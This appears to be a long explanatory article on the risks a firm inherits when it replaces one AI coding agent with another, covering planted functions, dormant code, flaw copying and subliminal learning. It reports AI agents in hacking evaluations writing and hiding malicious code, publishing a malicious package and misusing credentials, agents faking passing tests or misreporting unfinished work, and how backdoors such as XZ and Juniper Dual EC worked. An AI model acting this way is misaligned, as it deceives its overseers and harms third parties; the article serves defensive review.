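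The agent had deliberately written harmful code and tried to hide its purpose, so this would have been a covert function if the maintainer had accepted it. But the agent was apparently still trying to solve the challenge. It had found the developer's e-mail domain in its test environment and wrongly concluded that infecting his projects would get it into the target system. Some prompts had also misled agents into believing the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules, although agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that the people were real.

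Anthropic disclosed the other incident in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had told Mythos 5 that a hacking exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the model had internet access by mistake. The model found setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package. It wrote a malicious package under that name and published it on PyPI, the public site where Python programmers download packages. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems.

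Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Anthropic concluded that none of its models had pursued a goal of its own in these incidents. That conclusion serves Anthropic's interests, but it fits the details the company published, which show the model working on the exercise throughout.

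Both incidents happened during hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and neither agent was maintaining software for an employer. Still, one agent wrote malicious code, disguised it, lobbied for it and tried to hide what it had done, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. This rules out the claim that current models would never do these things without such instructions. As far as anyone can tell, neither agent had an aim beyond its task.

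There appears to be no publicly known case of a misaligned model planting a function for its own ends in a production codebase. This is some evidence that such functions are uncommon, since many people read AI-written code in public projects. But outsiders cannot read most private code, companies rarely publish what they find in it, and a well-made planted function could pass for a mistake. The lack of known cases therefore does not show that such functions are impossible or even very rare.

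### Anthropic's own risk assessments

In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) listed "code backdoors to help future misaligned models" among the ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, and it kept this on the list in an April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that models writing large amounts of critical code for governments or AI developers might insert security vulnerabilities and exploit them, and rated the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings combine several dangers and do not estimate how many backdoors exist.

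The August report relies heavily on the claim that current models are bad at acting in secret. According to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's evidence is that the models are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. Anthropic also expects that a model would need many attempts to do something harmful before it succeeded, and that monitoring would catch at least one of them.

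That second point depends on the number of attempts. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, the probability that it misses all of 30 independent attempts is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The probability that it misses a single attempt is 90%, and one well-placed backdoor may be enough. The attempts also may not be independent, because a model that can hide one can probably hide the others in the same way.

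Anthropic accepts that many of its other conclusions would fail if the models were better at secrecy than it believes. thezvi thinks that belief is probably correct for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice if it were wrong. He points out that Anthropic found its models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The earliest break-in dated from April, but Anthropic didn't begin its review until late July. It also hadn't examined the transcripts of AISI's runs when it published the August report.

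This argument is less reassuring for the example firm than for Anthropic. Anthropic relies on monitoring what its models do inside the company, whereas the firm merged 800,000 lines of code that no person had read.

### XZ Utils, a human precedent

People fear that a misaligned model might hide a backdoor in code it was trusted to write, and a person has already done this. XZ Utils is a compression program included in most versions of Linux. In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it and did useful work for more than two years. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked volunteer who ran the project to accept more help, and he eventually gave Jia Tan the authority to publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. Anyone with a particular secret key could use it to run commands on affected computers through OpenSSH, the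 program administrators use to log in remotely.

Reading the project's source code would probably not have exposed the backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden the malicious program in compressed files that looked like test data and did nothing by themselves. A build script extracted it, but only on certain Linux systems, and the altered script was in the published download, not in the project's Git repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on his test machine were using more processing power than they should. Most of the affected systems were development versions, but a slightly more efficient backdoor might well have reached production systems around the world.

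Jia Tan's years of good work were part of the attack, so an old model's good record can't show that all its code is harmless. A coding agent would find such an attack easier in some ways, because the firm gives it access on the first day and it writes far more code than any volunteer, which leaves more places to hide something. But an agent often starts a task with no memory of the previous one, whereas Jia Tan could remember a plan for two years. Agents may sometimes get around this. In AISI's tests, one agent left public notes on how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

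The XZ Utils backdoor was discovered by luck, so we can't use it to estimate how common such backdoors are. It does show that a backdoor can persist long after it becomes widely known. In August 2025, 17 months after Freund's warning, researchers found at least 35 ready-made Linux packages online that still contained it.

### Hard cases

The XZ backdoor clearly fits the definition of a covert function, since somebody deliberately added it and hid it. Much of what a new owner finds will be harder to classify.

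Suppose a reviewer finds an undocumented login that accepts the name "debug" without a password. Somebody must have written it on purpose, but programmers often add such logins for testing and forget to remove them. Missing documentation is not concealment by itself, but the login is a covert function if its author took some step to hide it, such as by disguising it as something else or leaving it out of a summary that listed every other change. Whatever the author intended, the firm has to close the login because an intruder can use it.

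A test that always passes doesn't alter the finished program, but it misleads everyone who relies on the result. If the agent wrote the test that way by mistake, it is a hidden flaw. If the agent knew that the test could never fail and presented it as a real check, it is a covert function, because it was put in the codebase on purpose and its real behaviour is hidden. Even then, the agent may only have wanted to finish the task, so covert functions include more than those a model plants for its own later use.

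The most difficult case to classify is a shortcut that the model knew was wrong and did not mention. For example, it might round yen as if they were euros, note in its reasoning that this will produce wrong invoices, and report that billing is complete. The model foresaw the wrong invoices but didn't intend them, so on a strict reading this is an ordinary hidden flaw. But it makes more sense to count it as covert, because a model that has knowingly reported unfinished work as complete may have done so elsewhere, and the firm would want to look for other cases.

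Anthropic's definition of misalignment leads to a similar result. As thezvi quotes it, a model's internal processing is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable and it could affect the output. The processing behind the knowing shortcut would probably count as misaligned, but that behind an honest mistake about yen would not. However, Anthropic's "low" rating covers only catastrophic dangers in which a model does harm on purpose, not sloppy code or honest mistakes, so it doesn't indicate how many ordinary flaws the example firm has inherited.

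To sort these cases, the firm would need to find out what information the old model had when it wrote the code. The best evidence would be the logs of its working sessions, if they include its reasoning, but the firm may lose these logs when it closes its account with the old supplier.

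## How dormant code becomes active after the change

Replacing a model makes dormant code more likely to be triggered. The organisation closes accounts, installs new programs and changes settings, and the new model calls old functions in ways the old model never did. In each of the three cases below, investigators or researchers worked out in detail how existing code became dangerous, although none of the cases involved AI.

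### Changed surroundings: Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked without trouble on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and motion. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, this let engineers restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

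The function converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, the number could not get that high. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number passed the limit about 37 seconds into the sequence. The error made the reference system shut down. The backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it ran the same software. The main computer then treated the failed system's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

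The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, believing that their values could not grow too large. The board found no sign that anyone had checked this belief against flight-path data, and no explanation in the source code for leaving the three unprotected. Tests did not reveal the problem either, because the specification did not include Ariane 5's flight path and the full flight simulations used a stand-in for the reference system. When investigators later ran the real software with data from the flight, it failed in the same way.

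Years of trouble-free use are therefore evidence only about the conditions the software has run under so far. For example, the yen routine from the first section could start running as soon as the new model adds Japan to the list of countries. The old model's tests may not reveal a problem if they contain only euro amounts.

Even if each trigger is unlikely, at least one of many may well occur. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose all 100 of the example firm's serious hidden flaws are dormant, and each has an independent 2% chance of being triggered in a given year. The chance that at least one becomes active is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the change of model doubles each flaw's chance to 4%, the firm should expect four active flaws that year instead of two, and the chance of at least one rises to 98%.

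### Old code switched on again: Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital switched on code it had not used for nine years and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The old code was in SMARS, the system that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges. SMARS could split a customer's order into smaller ones and send them separately. A function called Power Peg had once done this, using a counter to stop when it had filled the customer's order.

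| When | What Knight did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using Power Peg but left it on the servers | Other programs could still call it |
| 2005 | Moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg | Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was full |
| 2012 | Wrote code for a new stock exchange programme and reused the flag (an on/off setting) that had once started Power Peg | The flag would start the new code on an updated server and Power Peg on any other |
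| From July 27, 2012 | Installed the new code on eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one | The eighth server still had Power Peg, and nobody checked |

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth sent orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

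While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Orders with the flag were still arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg as well.

The SEC concluded that a retest in 2005 or a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). Reading the new version of the source code would probably not have helped, because the danger came from an old version on one server. Similarly, a new model that sees only the current codebase may reuse a flag that looks free, without knowing that a forgotten server or an old saved setting still gives the flag its former meaning.

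### An entry point used by someone else: Juniper ScreenOS

Juniper Networks makes devices that companies and government agencies use for encrypted connections. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. The code could let an attacker decrypt those connections. To find out how, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues compared successive versions of ScreenOS (*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, 2016).

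Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders can't predict. From 2008, ScreenOS generated them with Dual EC, an algorithm designed by the US National Security Agency. Dual EC uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve (a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers). It keeps a secret number s as its internal state. At each step it outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, and the x-coordinate of sP becomes the next state.

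Suppose an attacker knows a number d for which P = dQ. From the output they can work out the point sQ, and then multiply it by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

As far as is publicly known, nobody can calculate d from P and Q, but a person who chooses Q can choose it so that they know d from the start. The output omits two of the coordinate's 32 bytes, but a computer can try all 65,536 possibilities. With d and the full coordinate, that person can calculate the next state and every later "random" number, including those that protect the connection.

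Juniper used its own Q and also added a second generator to process Dual EC's output, which should have blocked this attack. By default, the second generator never ran, because its loop required a counter to be below 32 and another function had already set that counter to 32. The 2008 version also lengthened a random number that each device sends unencrypted when a connection begins, from 20 bytes to 32, and an attacker needs only about 26. So anybody who knew the d for Juniper's Q could have decrypted traffic. Juniper has never explained how it generated Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone knew d.

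In 2012 an unknown intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another value. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the same research, shows that little else had to change. The intruder also updated the expected answer in the generator's self-test so that the test still passed. Official versions of ScreenOS contained the intruder's Q for about three years. The researchers put their own Q on a real device and decrypted its connections from recorded traffic, confirming that the method works.

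No test of the output could have exposed the swap, because the numbers look equally random to anyone who doesn't know d. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS had also failed to notice that the second generator never ran. Juniper's first repair only restored its original Q, which shut out the intruder but left the entry point in place. Juniper didn't promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the research.

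The intruder needed to make only a small change because, as far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers had written everything else four years earlier. An entry point in inherited code can likewise become useful to someone who didn't help create it.

### Who could use a function planted by a retired model?

Some planted functions become useless once the model that wrote them is retired, because the firm has closed its accounts and the model can no longer send the input they need. A function that needs a fixed password known only to the old model is one example. The XZ Utils backdoor would likewise have been useless to anyone without its secret key. But a planted function might still matter in four ways.

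Dormant code may become active without anyone triggering it. It would need a condition it can check for itself, such as a date or a missing account, and enough permissions to do damage. A human programmer has already written code like this. Davis Lu, a software developer at a company based in Ohio, began sabotaging its systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities, according to the US Department of Justice. One of his programs checked whether his account was still active in the company's directory. When the company dismissed him in September 2019 and disabled the account, the program locked out all users, affecting thousands of people around the world.

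A model could easily write code that stays dormant until the model is replaced, although there is no known case of this. Such code would serve the model's aims only if damage or leaked data could advance them without further instructions. An accidental version is much more likely. For example, if a nightly job that deletes old customer records runs under the old model's account, closing the account stops the deletions, and the firm may not notice for months.

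An outsider may also find the entry point, but can use it only if it is reachable from outside the firm and either needs no secret or has one that the outsider can learn or replace, as Juniper's intruder did. Criminals who break into web servers often leave backdoors that contact an internet domain for instructions, and some later let the domain's registration lapse. The Hacker News' *Expired Domains* (2025) reports that researchers at watchTowr registered more than 40 such domains, for as little as $20 each, and gained control of over 4,000 backdoors. They did this for research, but a criminal could have bought the same domains.

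Legitimate software can depend on a lapsed domain too. watchTowr Labs' *Backdooring Your Backdoors* describes a 2024 experiment in which an unregistered domain let the researchers issue trusted security certificates for any website ending in .mobi. Previously used domains made up 20% of new registrations in the first half of 2026, or about 65,000 a day, according to ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks* (2026). Most of those buyers may be harmless, so the figure does not measure attacks. Still, an outsider is the most plausible of the four users, and can exploit an honest mistake as well as a planted function.

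A third possible user, so far hypothetical, is another running copy of the old model. Copies may still work for other customers after the firm drops the model. To use the function, a copy would need tools and a network connection to the firm, and it would have to act without its own supervisors stopping it. In AISI's hacking tests, agents with open internet access took unauthorised actions against strangers, so this condition is plausible. The copy would also need to know that the function existed. Copies don't normally share a memory, but one might guess what another would have written or find notes it had left in public. The copy would also have to share the aim behind the function, and there is no evidence that current models have such a lasting common aim. This user is therefore possible but unlikely at present.

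The fourth possible user, also hypothetical, is a later model from the same developer. Anthropic has listed backdoors that might help future misaligned models as a risk. The later model would have to recognise the function and have a reason to use it, even though its developer had trained it differently. No experiment described so far shows both. Access is less of an obstacle, because a firm that upgrades to its supplier's next version gives that version the whole codebase. If the firm changes supplier instead, the later model has no access unless the firm returns as a customer. This user is therefore less plausible after a change of supplier than after an upgrade, but nobody has the data to estimate either probability.

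The objection is strongest for functions that only the old model, or something very similar, could use. It fails for code that acts by itself and for code that outsiders can use, which are also the two cases with real precedents.

### What to do on the day of the change

There appears to be no official checklist for replacing a coding agent, so these tasks come mainly from the cases above.

| Task | What it catches | What it misses |
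|---|---|---|
| Revoke the old model's credentials | Anyone who tries to log in with its accounts or keys | Entry points in the code itself, such as a login that accepts a fixed password |
| List scheduled jobs | Work that starts by itself, including jobs that use the old model's account | A date check inside a program that runs all day |
| List outgoing connections | Programs that contact unknown addresses or lapsed domains | Connections that a program opens only after its trigger |
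| List unused flags | Settings that could start old code, as at Knight | Triggers that are not settings, such as the first yen invoice |
| Remove code that never runs | Old functions that a later change could start by mistake | Flaws in code that runs regularly, as on Ariane 5 |
| Change one thing at a time | Which change caused a failure | Failures that appear weeks later or need two changes together |
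| Keep a way back | Failures that begin soon after a change | Harm already done, and flaws that the earlier version shares |

The firm should make the three lists before it revokes anything, so that it can see which jobs and programs use the old model's accounts and move them to new accounts. The search for credentials should include accounts and access keys that the old model created, as well as those the firm gave it. Disabling an account at first is safer than deleting it, because the firm can restore it if something important stops. Staff should be watching when the firm disables an account, because a program that reacts to a closed account, as Lu's did, will act then, whether its author meant harm or forgot about the dependency.

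A list of connections is more useful if it combines network records, which show what programs have contacted recently, with a search of the source code, which can find addresses they have not contacted yet. Neither will find an address that a program builds only when needed. The firm should also check who owns each domain on the list and when its registration expires.

Removing unused code takes longer than a day. The firm first has to record which functions run, preferably over a full year, since some are needed only for the annual accounts or for restoring a backup. It also has to check whether the unused code was supposed to run. Juniper's second generator never ran, and a programmer who deleted it would have removed the intended protection while leaving the fault that kept it from working. The Ariane inquiry recommended a broader rule, that no software function should run in flight unless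 it is needed. That rule would have excluded the alignment function, which ran on every flight. The firm has to remove any code it discards from every server.

If the firm closes the old accounts, installs the new model's first changes and deletes unused code on the same afternoon, and invoices then stop, it will have three possible causes to investigate. Making these changes one at a time takes longer, which may be hard under a government deadline, but the firm can at least leave a few hours between the steps that affect its most important systems.

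The firm should keep the last working version of the software so that it can switch back if needed, without restoring the old model's access. It should rehearse switching back on a spare system with current data and settings, because Knight's staff went back to older code while the flag was still in use and made the problem worse. It should also decide in advance who may disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on this, and SMARS kept trading while they looked for the fault.

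## How the new model copies the old model's flaws

When the new model starts work, it reads the firm's existing code to find out how things are done there. If the firm asks it to let customers download old contracts, the obvious example to follow is the feature for downloading old invoices, which doesn't check who owns the invoice. The new model may leave out the same check, which would give the firm a second flaw of the same kind in code the old model never touched.

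*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven earlier models, including GPT-4o, on completing code of a kind that had often contained bugs. Of the bugs they produced, 44% were identical to historical ones. But those models only filled in a fragment, while a coding agent chooses which files to open, so it may find better or worse examples.

The most direct evidence on current agents comes from an ETH Zurich study, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The study gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the surrounding code.

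### Web applications beside flawed neighbours

In the first set of 96 tasks, agents had to write the server side of 24 web applications, each in four programming frameworks. The project contained either no other applications or up to five finished, unrelated ones. Each of these had a secure and an insecure version, both working. The insecure versions had flaws from seven common classes, including careless password storage and failure to check what a user may see. An attempt succeeded only if the new application did everything it should and withstood the researchers' attacks.

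The success rate was on average 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours than with none, and 4.4 points higher with secure ones. These effects are small. Each of the three models made 288 attempts per condition, so the 2.1-point drop for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 amounts to six attempts and could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did 12.5 points better with secure neighbours than with insecure ones. All three models also reacted more strongly to five neighbours than to one when the prompt told them to follow the existing style.

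Two other AI models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, had written the first versions of the neighbouring code, so the agents were in much the same position as a new model taking over an old one's code. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 worked only beside code from other suppliers' models, and it lost the most, 4.5 points. Changing supplier therefore gives no obvious protection against copying flaws.

### Real projects

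The effect was much larger in real software. Sun and colleagues took five open-source C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. In these languages, a program that doesn't check the length of its input may read or overwrite memory it shouldn't, which an attacker can sometimes exploit. The researchers picked 20 places with a known flaw of this kind, cut out the code, and asked the agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the danger. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure.

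An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the flaw didn't crash it. Five agents each made 100 attempts per version. All five succeeded less often with insecure code nearby, including the two newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The drops ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 42.0%.

In one task, Sol had to write code for OpenSC, a project for working with smart cards, that adds two bytes to the end of a file path. The code for another brand of card already did this. In the secure version, that code first checked that the path had room for two more bytes, but the other version lacked this check. Sol found the existing code in both versions and copied its logic each time. When given the malicious input, the program crashed only in the version without the check.

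The 35.4-point difference doesn't apply to every task a firm might give an agent. The researchers chose places where they knew a serious mistake was possible and the agent had similar code to copy. Only 253 of the 804 flaws they screened had similar code elsewhere in the project. Twenty tasks is also a small sample, and five attempts at the same task are not independent evidence. Still, luck can hardly explain a difference this large in all five agents.

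The agents may also have seen these public projects in training. Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its attempts, but failed because the researchers had cut off network access. An agent working on a private codebase has no memory of the original code to counter a bad example, so it might copy even more flaws.

### Which flaws spread

Agents working near insecure web applications mostly repeated the class of flaw they had seen, rather than becoming careless in general. When the neighbouring applications contained only classes of flaw that couldn't occur in the new one, Sun and colleagues found small, inconsistent changes. The largest increases were in badly protected passwords, file paths that let a user reach files outside the intended folder, and web pages that run a script inserted by someone else. Missing permission checks, like the one in the invoice feature, were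 not among the top three.

Ordinary untidiness seems to matter less. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) compared tidy and messy versions of the same projects in 660 trials with Claude Code. The mess didn't change how often the agent succeeded, but on tidy code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) and went back to files 34% less often. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells tools for keeping code tidy and had no commercial reason to want unchanged success rates.

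The new model may make more mistakes when it builds on the old model's code than on human-written code, even if it doesn't copy any particular flaw. In the experiments in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), agents had to extend human-written and agent-written versions of the same feature. Their changes did worse overall on the agent-written versions, sometimes even when both versions had passed their original tests.

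### What instructions can do

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, telling an agent to follow the house style made the copying worse. GLM 5.3's loss beside insecure neighbours doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C and C++ projects, the gap widened for all five agents and reached 55 points for Sol. The instruction also increased the benefit of secure neighbours in the web tasks.

The researchers then warned the agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. This narrowed the gap for every agent in the C and C++ projects. In the web tasks, the warning brought Opus 5 back to the level it reached without neighbours, but didn't help Sol. Agents given the warning also gained less from secure neighbours than agents told to follow the style. They seem to have relied less on existing code, whether good or bad.

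In the C and C++ projects, a general reminder to follow good security practice worked better than the warning for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, but worse for the two OpenAI models. Under either instruction, success rates were still 11 to 32 points lower beside insecure code than beside secure code. With the reminder, Sol succeeded in all 100 attempts beside secure code but in only 68 beside insecure code.

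### The agents often recognised the flaw

Ignorance explains only part of this. After three of the agents wrote flawed C and C++ code, the researchers asked each one, in the same conversation, whether its code contained any bugs. On average, the agents named the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases.

In a separate branch of each conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, it answered that it had followed other code in the project, which had a similar flaw. This explanation fits the experiment, in which only the nearby code differed, though a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong. The 69.9% is harder to interpret because the researchers asked only about flawed code, so the agents' false-alarm rate on sound code is unknown.

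Agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless asked. Opus 5.5 warned about it in the final message in 11.8% of its flawed attempts, Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

### How far copying could go

Each of these experiments covered a single step. Sun and colleagues warn that a copied flaw can serve as the example for the next task, making a codebase steadily less secure. A toy model based on Sol's results offers only a rough illustration of how far this could go.

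Suppose the example firm has 100 functions that do the same kind of job, and a share f of them lack a safety check. Sol failed 9% of the time with secure code nearby and 58% of the time with insecure code nearby. With a straight line between those two points, the probability that a new function of this kind is flawed is

p = 0.09 + 0.49f

If half the old functions are flawed, p is 0.335. New functions are then flawed less often than old ones, so the share falls as the new model adds more. It stops falling when p equals f, which happens at f = 0.09/0.51, or about 0.18. Once the firm has N times as many of these functions as at the start, the share is

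f(N) = 0.18 + (f₀ − 0.18) × N^(−0.51)

where f₀ is the share at the start. The table compares this with two alternatives. In one, every prompt includes the security reminder, and Sol's results with the reminder give p = 0.32f. In the other, the firm repairs the 50 flawed functions before the new model begins.

| Functions of this kind | Flawed if the firm does nothing | Flawed with the reminder | Flawed after repairing first |
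|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 0 |
| 200 | 81 (40%) | 62 (31%) | 11 (5%) |
| 400 | 134 (34%) | 78 (19%) | 36 (9%) |
| 1,000 | 276 (28%) | 104 (10%) | 122 (12%) |

If the firm does nothing, the old flaws slow the clean-up but don't multiply out of control. The number of flawed functions still grows, and an attacker may need only one. With a model that ignored the old code and failed 9% of the time, there would have been 59 flawed functions at the first doubling, not 81.

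Repairing first leaves the firm with 70 fewer flawed functions at that point, because the firm repaired 50 and the new model therefore made 20 fewer copies. The reminder helps more slowly, but by the time the firm has 1,000 functions, it leaves slightly fewer flawed ones than a single round of repairs. Doing both would keep the number at zero, but only because Sol happened not to fail in its 100 attempts with the reminder and secure code nearby.

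The researchers' warning about decline therefore fits a clean codebase better than a flawed one. If the codebase starts with no flaws, the share of flawed code rises towards the same 18%, about twice what the new model would produce if it didn't copy flaws.

The straight line is the weakest assumption, because nobody has measured the points in between. If agents instead followed whichever pattern was more common, a codebase with slightly more than half its functions flawed would stay at about 58% flawed, and one with slightly less than half would improve towards 9%.

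The starting figures are uncertain too. They come from known weak spots, so they can't describe the firm's million lines as a whole. The 9% may also be too high, because the researchers counted code as a failure if it didn't compile or wasn't ready within 30 minutes, and a firm wouldn't merge such code. If all nine failures were of this kind, the share would keep falling towards zero. But the 9% could also be too low, because the researchers tested for one known flaw per task and would have missed any others. The toy model also assumes that the firm merges everything and never repairs or deletes a function.

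### Training the new model on the old model's code

The new model's developer may also have trained it on public projects that contain the old model's code before it took over. A firm can also fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples from the firm's own codebase.

Ordinary mistakes can spread when a model's faulty programs end up in the next model's training data, as *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes. Reviewing the code before training changes what the next model learns, because the data then favours code that meets the reviewer's standard. In an experiment in *Chasing Shadows* (2025), researchers trained ten generations of a model, each on the output of the one before, and performance clearly declined. Mixing in plenty of other data should reduce this decline.

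The new model may even pick up the old model's tendencies from code with nothing wrong in it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the method in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for an animal or a tendency towards misaligned behaviour. The teacher then writes something unrelated, such as number sequences or code, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, and the student often acquires the trait anyway.

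When van der Weijden and colleagues repeated part of this work, the effect varied widely in strength. One student based on the model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's output. Students based on another model, Ministral, hardly changed, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred.

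Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). Their explanation is that the trait shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's output shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction.

More worrying traits can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. They trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a female name and for none with a male name, so it had partly learned both the trigger and the response. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess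 tried to cheat in 58.3% of its games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Both experiments used numbers, so it is still unknown whether a backdoor would pass through code.

### When hidden traits can pass on

In nearly all of these experiments, the teacher and student came from the same base model, a general-purpose model that developers turn into more specialised versions. As Dubiński and colleagues note, Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues think this is because different models represent the same concept in different ways, so one model's traces have little effect on another.

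The condition may have exceptions, since *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes the results for transfer between different models as mixed. The two models also don't have to be identical. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), traits passed between small models saved at different stages of the same training run, though only weakly when both stages were early.

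Researchers also disagree about whether the effect would occur in ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. When they trained the whole model, the effect disappeared. Even with LoRA, it was fragile. In one setup, a student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the opening instruction from its training, but in only 13% without it. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), however, a stronger variant worked even when the researchers trained the whole model.

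An organisation that moves to another supplier's model, as the Pentagon did, therefore has little reason to worry that the new model will pick up hidden traits from the old code. Staying with the same supplier is riskier, because the new version may share the old one's base and the customer may have no way to find out. The risk also rises if the organisation fine-tunes the new model mostly on the old model's code, which is closer to the experiments than a developer's training on a broad mixture of data. An organisation that dropped the old model out of distrust would do better not to fine-tune a related model on the old code at all.

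### Repairing the examples first

Copying from nearby code is the more pressing problem, since it requires no training and occurred with models from three suppliers. Sun and colleagues advise developers to fix existing vulnerabilities before giving agents new tasks. The example firm can't repair a million lines before Tuesday, but it can start with the code that the new model is likely to imitate next, because agents mainly repeat flaws that fit the task.

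For the contract feature, that means adding the ownership check to the invoice feature, then checking the other functions that fetch customers' records. The ETH Zurich researchers found similar code by searching for approximate text matches and reading the results, and a firm could do the same before each important task. The firm could also ask the agent which existing code it plans to follow, and have a person read that code first.

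Until the firm has repaired those examples, it should leave "follow the house style" out of the prompt and include a security reminder. After the repair, the instruction may be worth restoring, because in the web tasks it led agents to copy more of the security practices from nearby secure code.

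## Searching the inherited code

Even after the example firm has repaired the code that the new model is about to imitate, most of the million lines still need searching. Assuming a careful reader gets through 200 lines an hour, the 800,000 unreviewed lines would take 4,000 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. So the firm has to decide where to look first and how much of the search to automate.

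| Step | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rank files by the harm they could do and by whether a person has read them | The places where a flaw would cost most | Dangerous files that look harmless, such as test data |
| Run static analysis and dependency checks | Unsafe patterns and outside packages with published flaws | Missing rules and flaws that nobody has published |
| Test with generated inputs | Crashes and memory errors | Wrong behaviour without a crash, and code that the inputs don't reach |
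| Have AI models search for vulnerabilities | Flaws that depend on several pieces of code | Breaches of rules that nobody wrote down |
| Have people read the highest-ranked files | Behaviour that makes no sense for the business | Everything further down the list |
| Confirm each finding with a working demonstration | False alarms from the other steps | Real flaws that the test system can't reproduce |

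The steps that take the least effort come first because they reduce how much people have to read. Confirmation is last in the table, but the firm should confirm findings as they come in, or its programmers will spend time repairing flaws that don't exist.

### Ranking, scanning and testing

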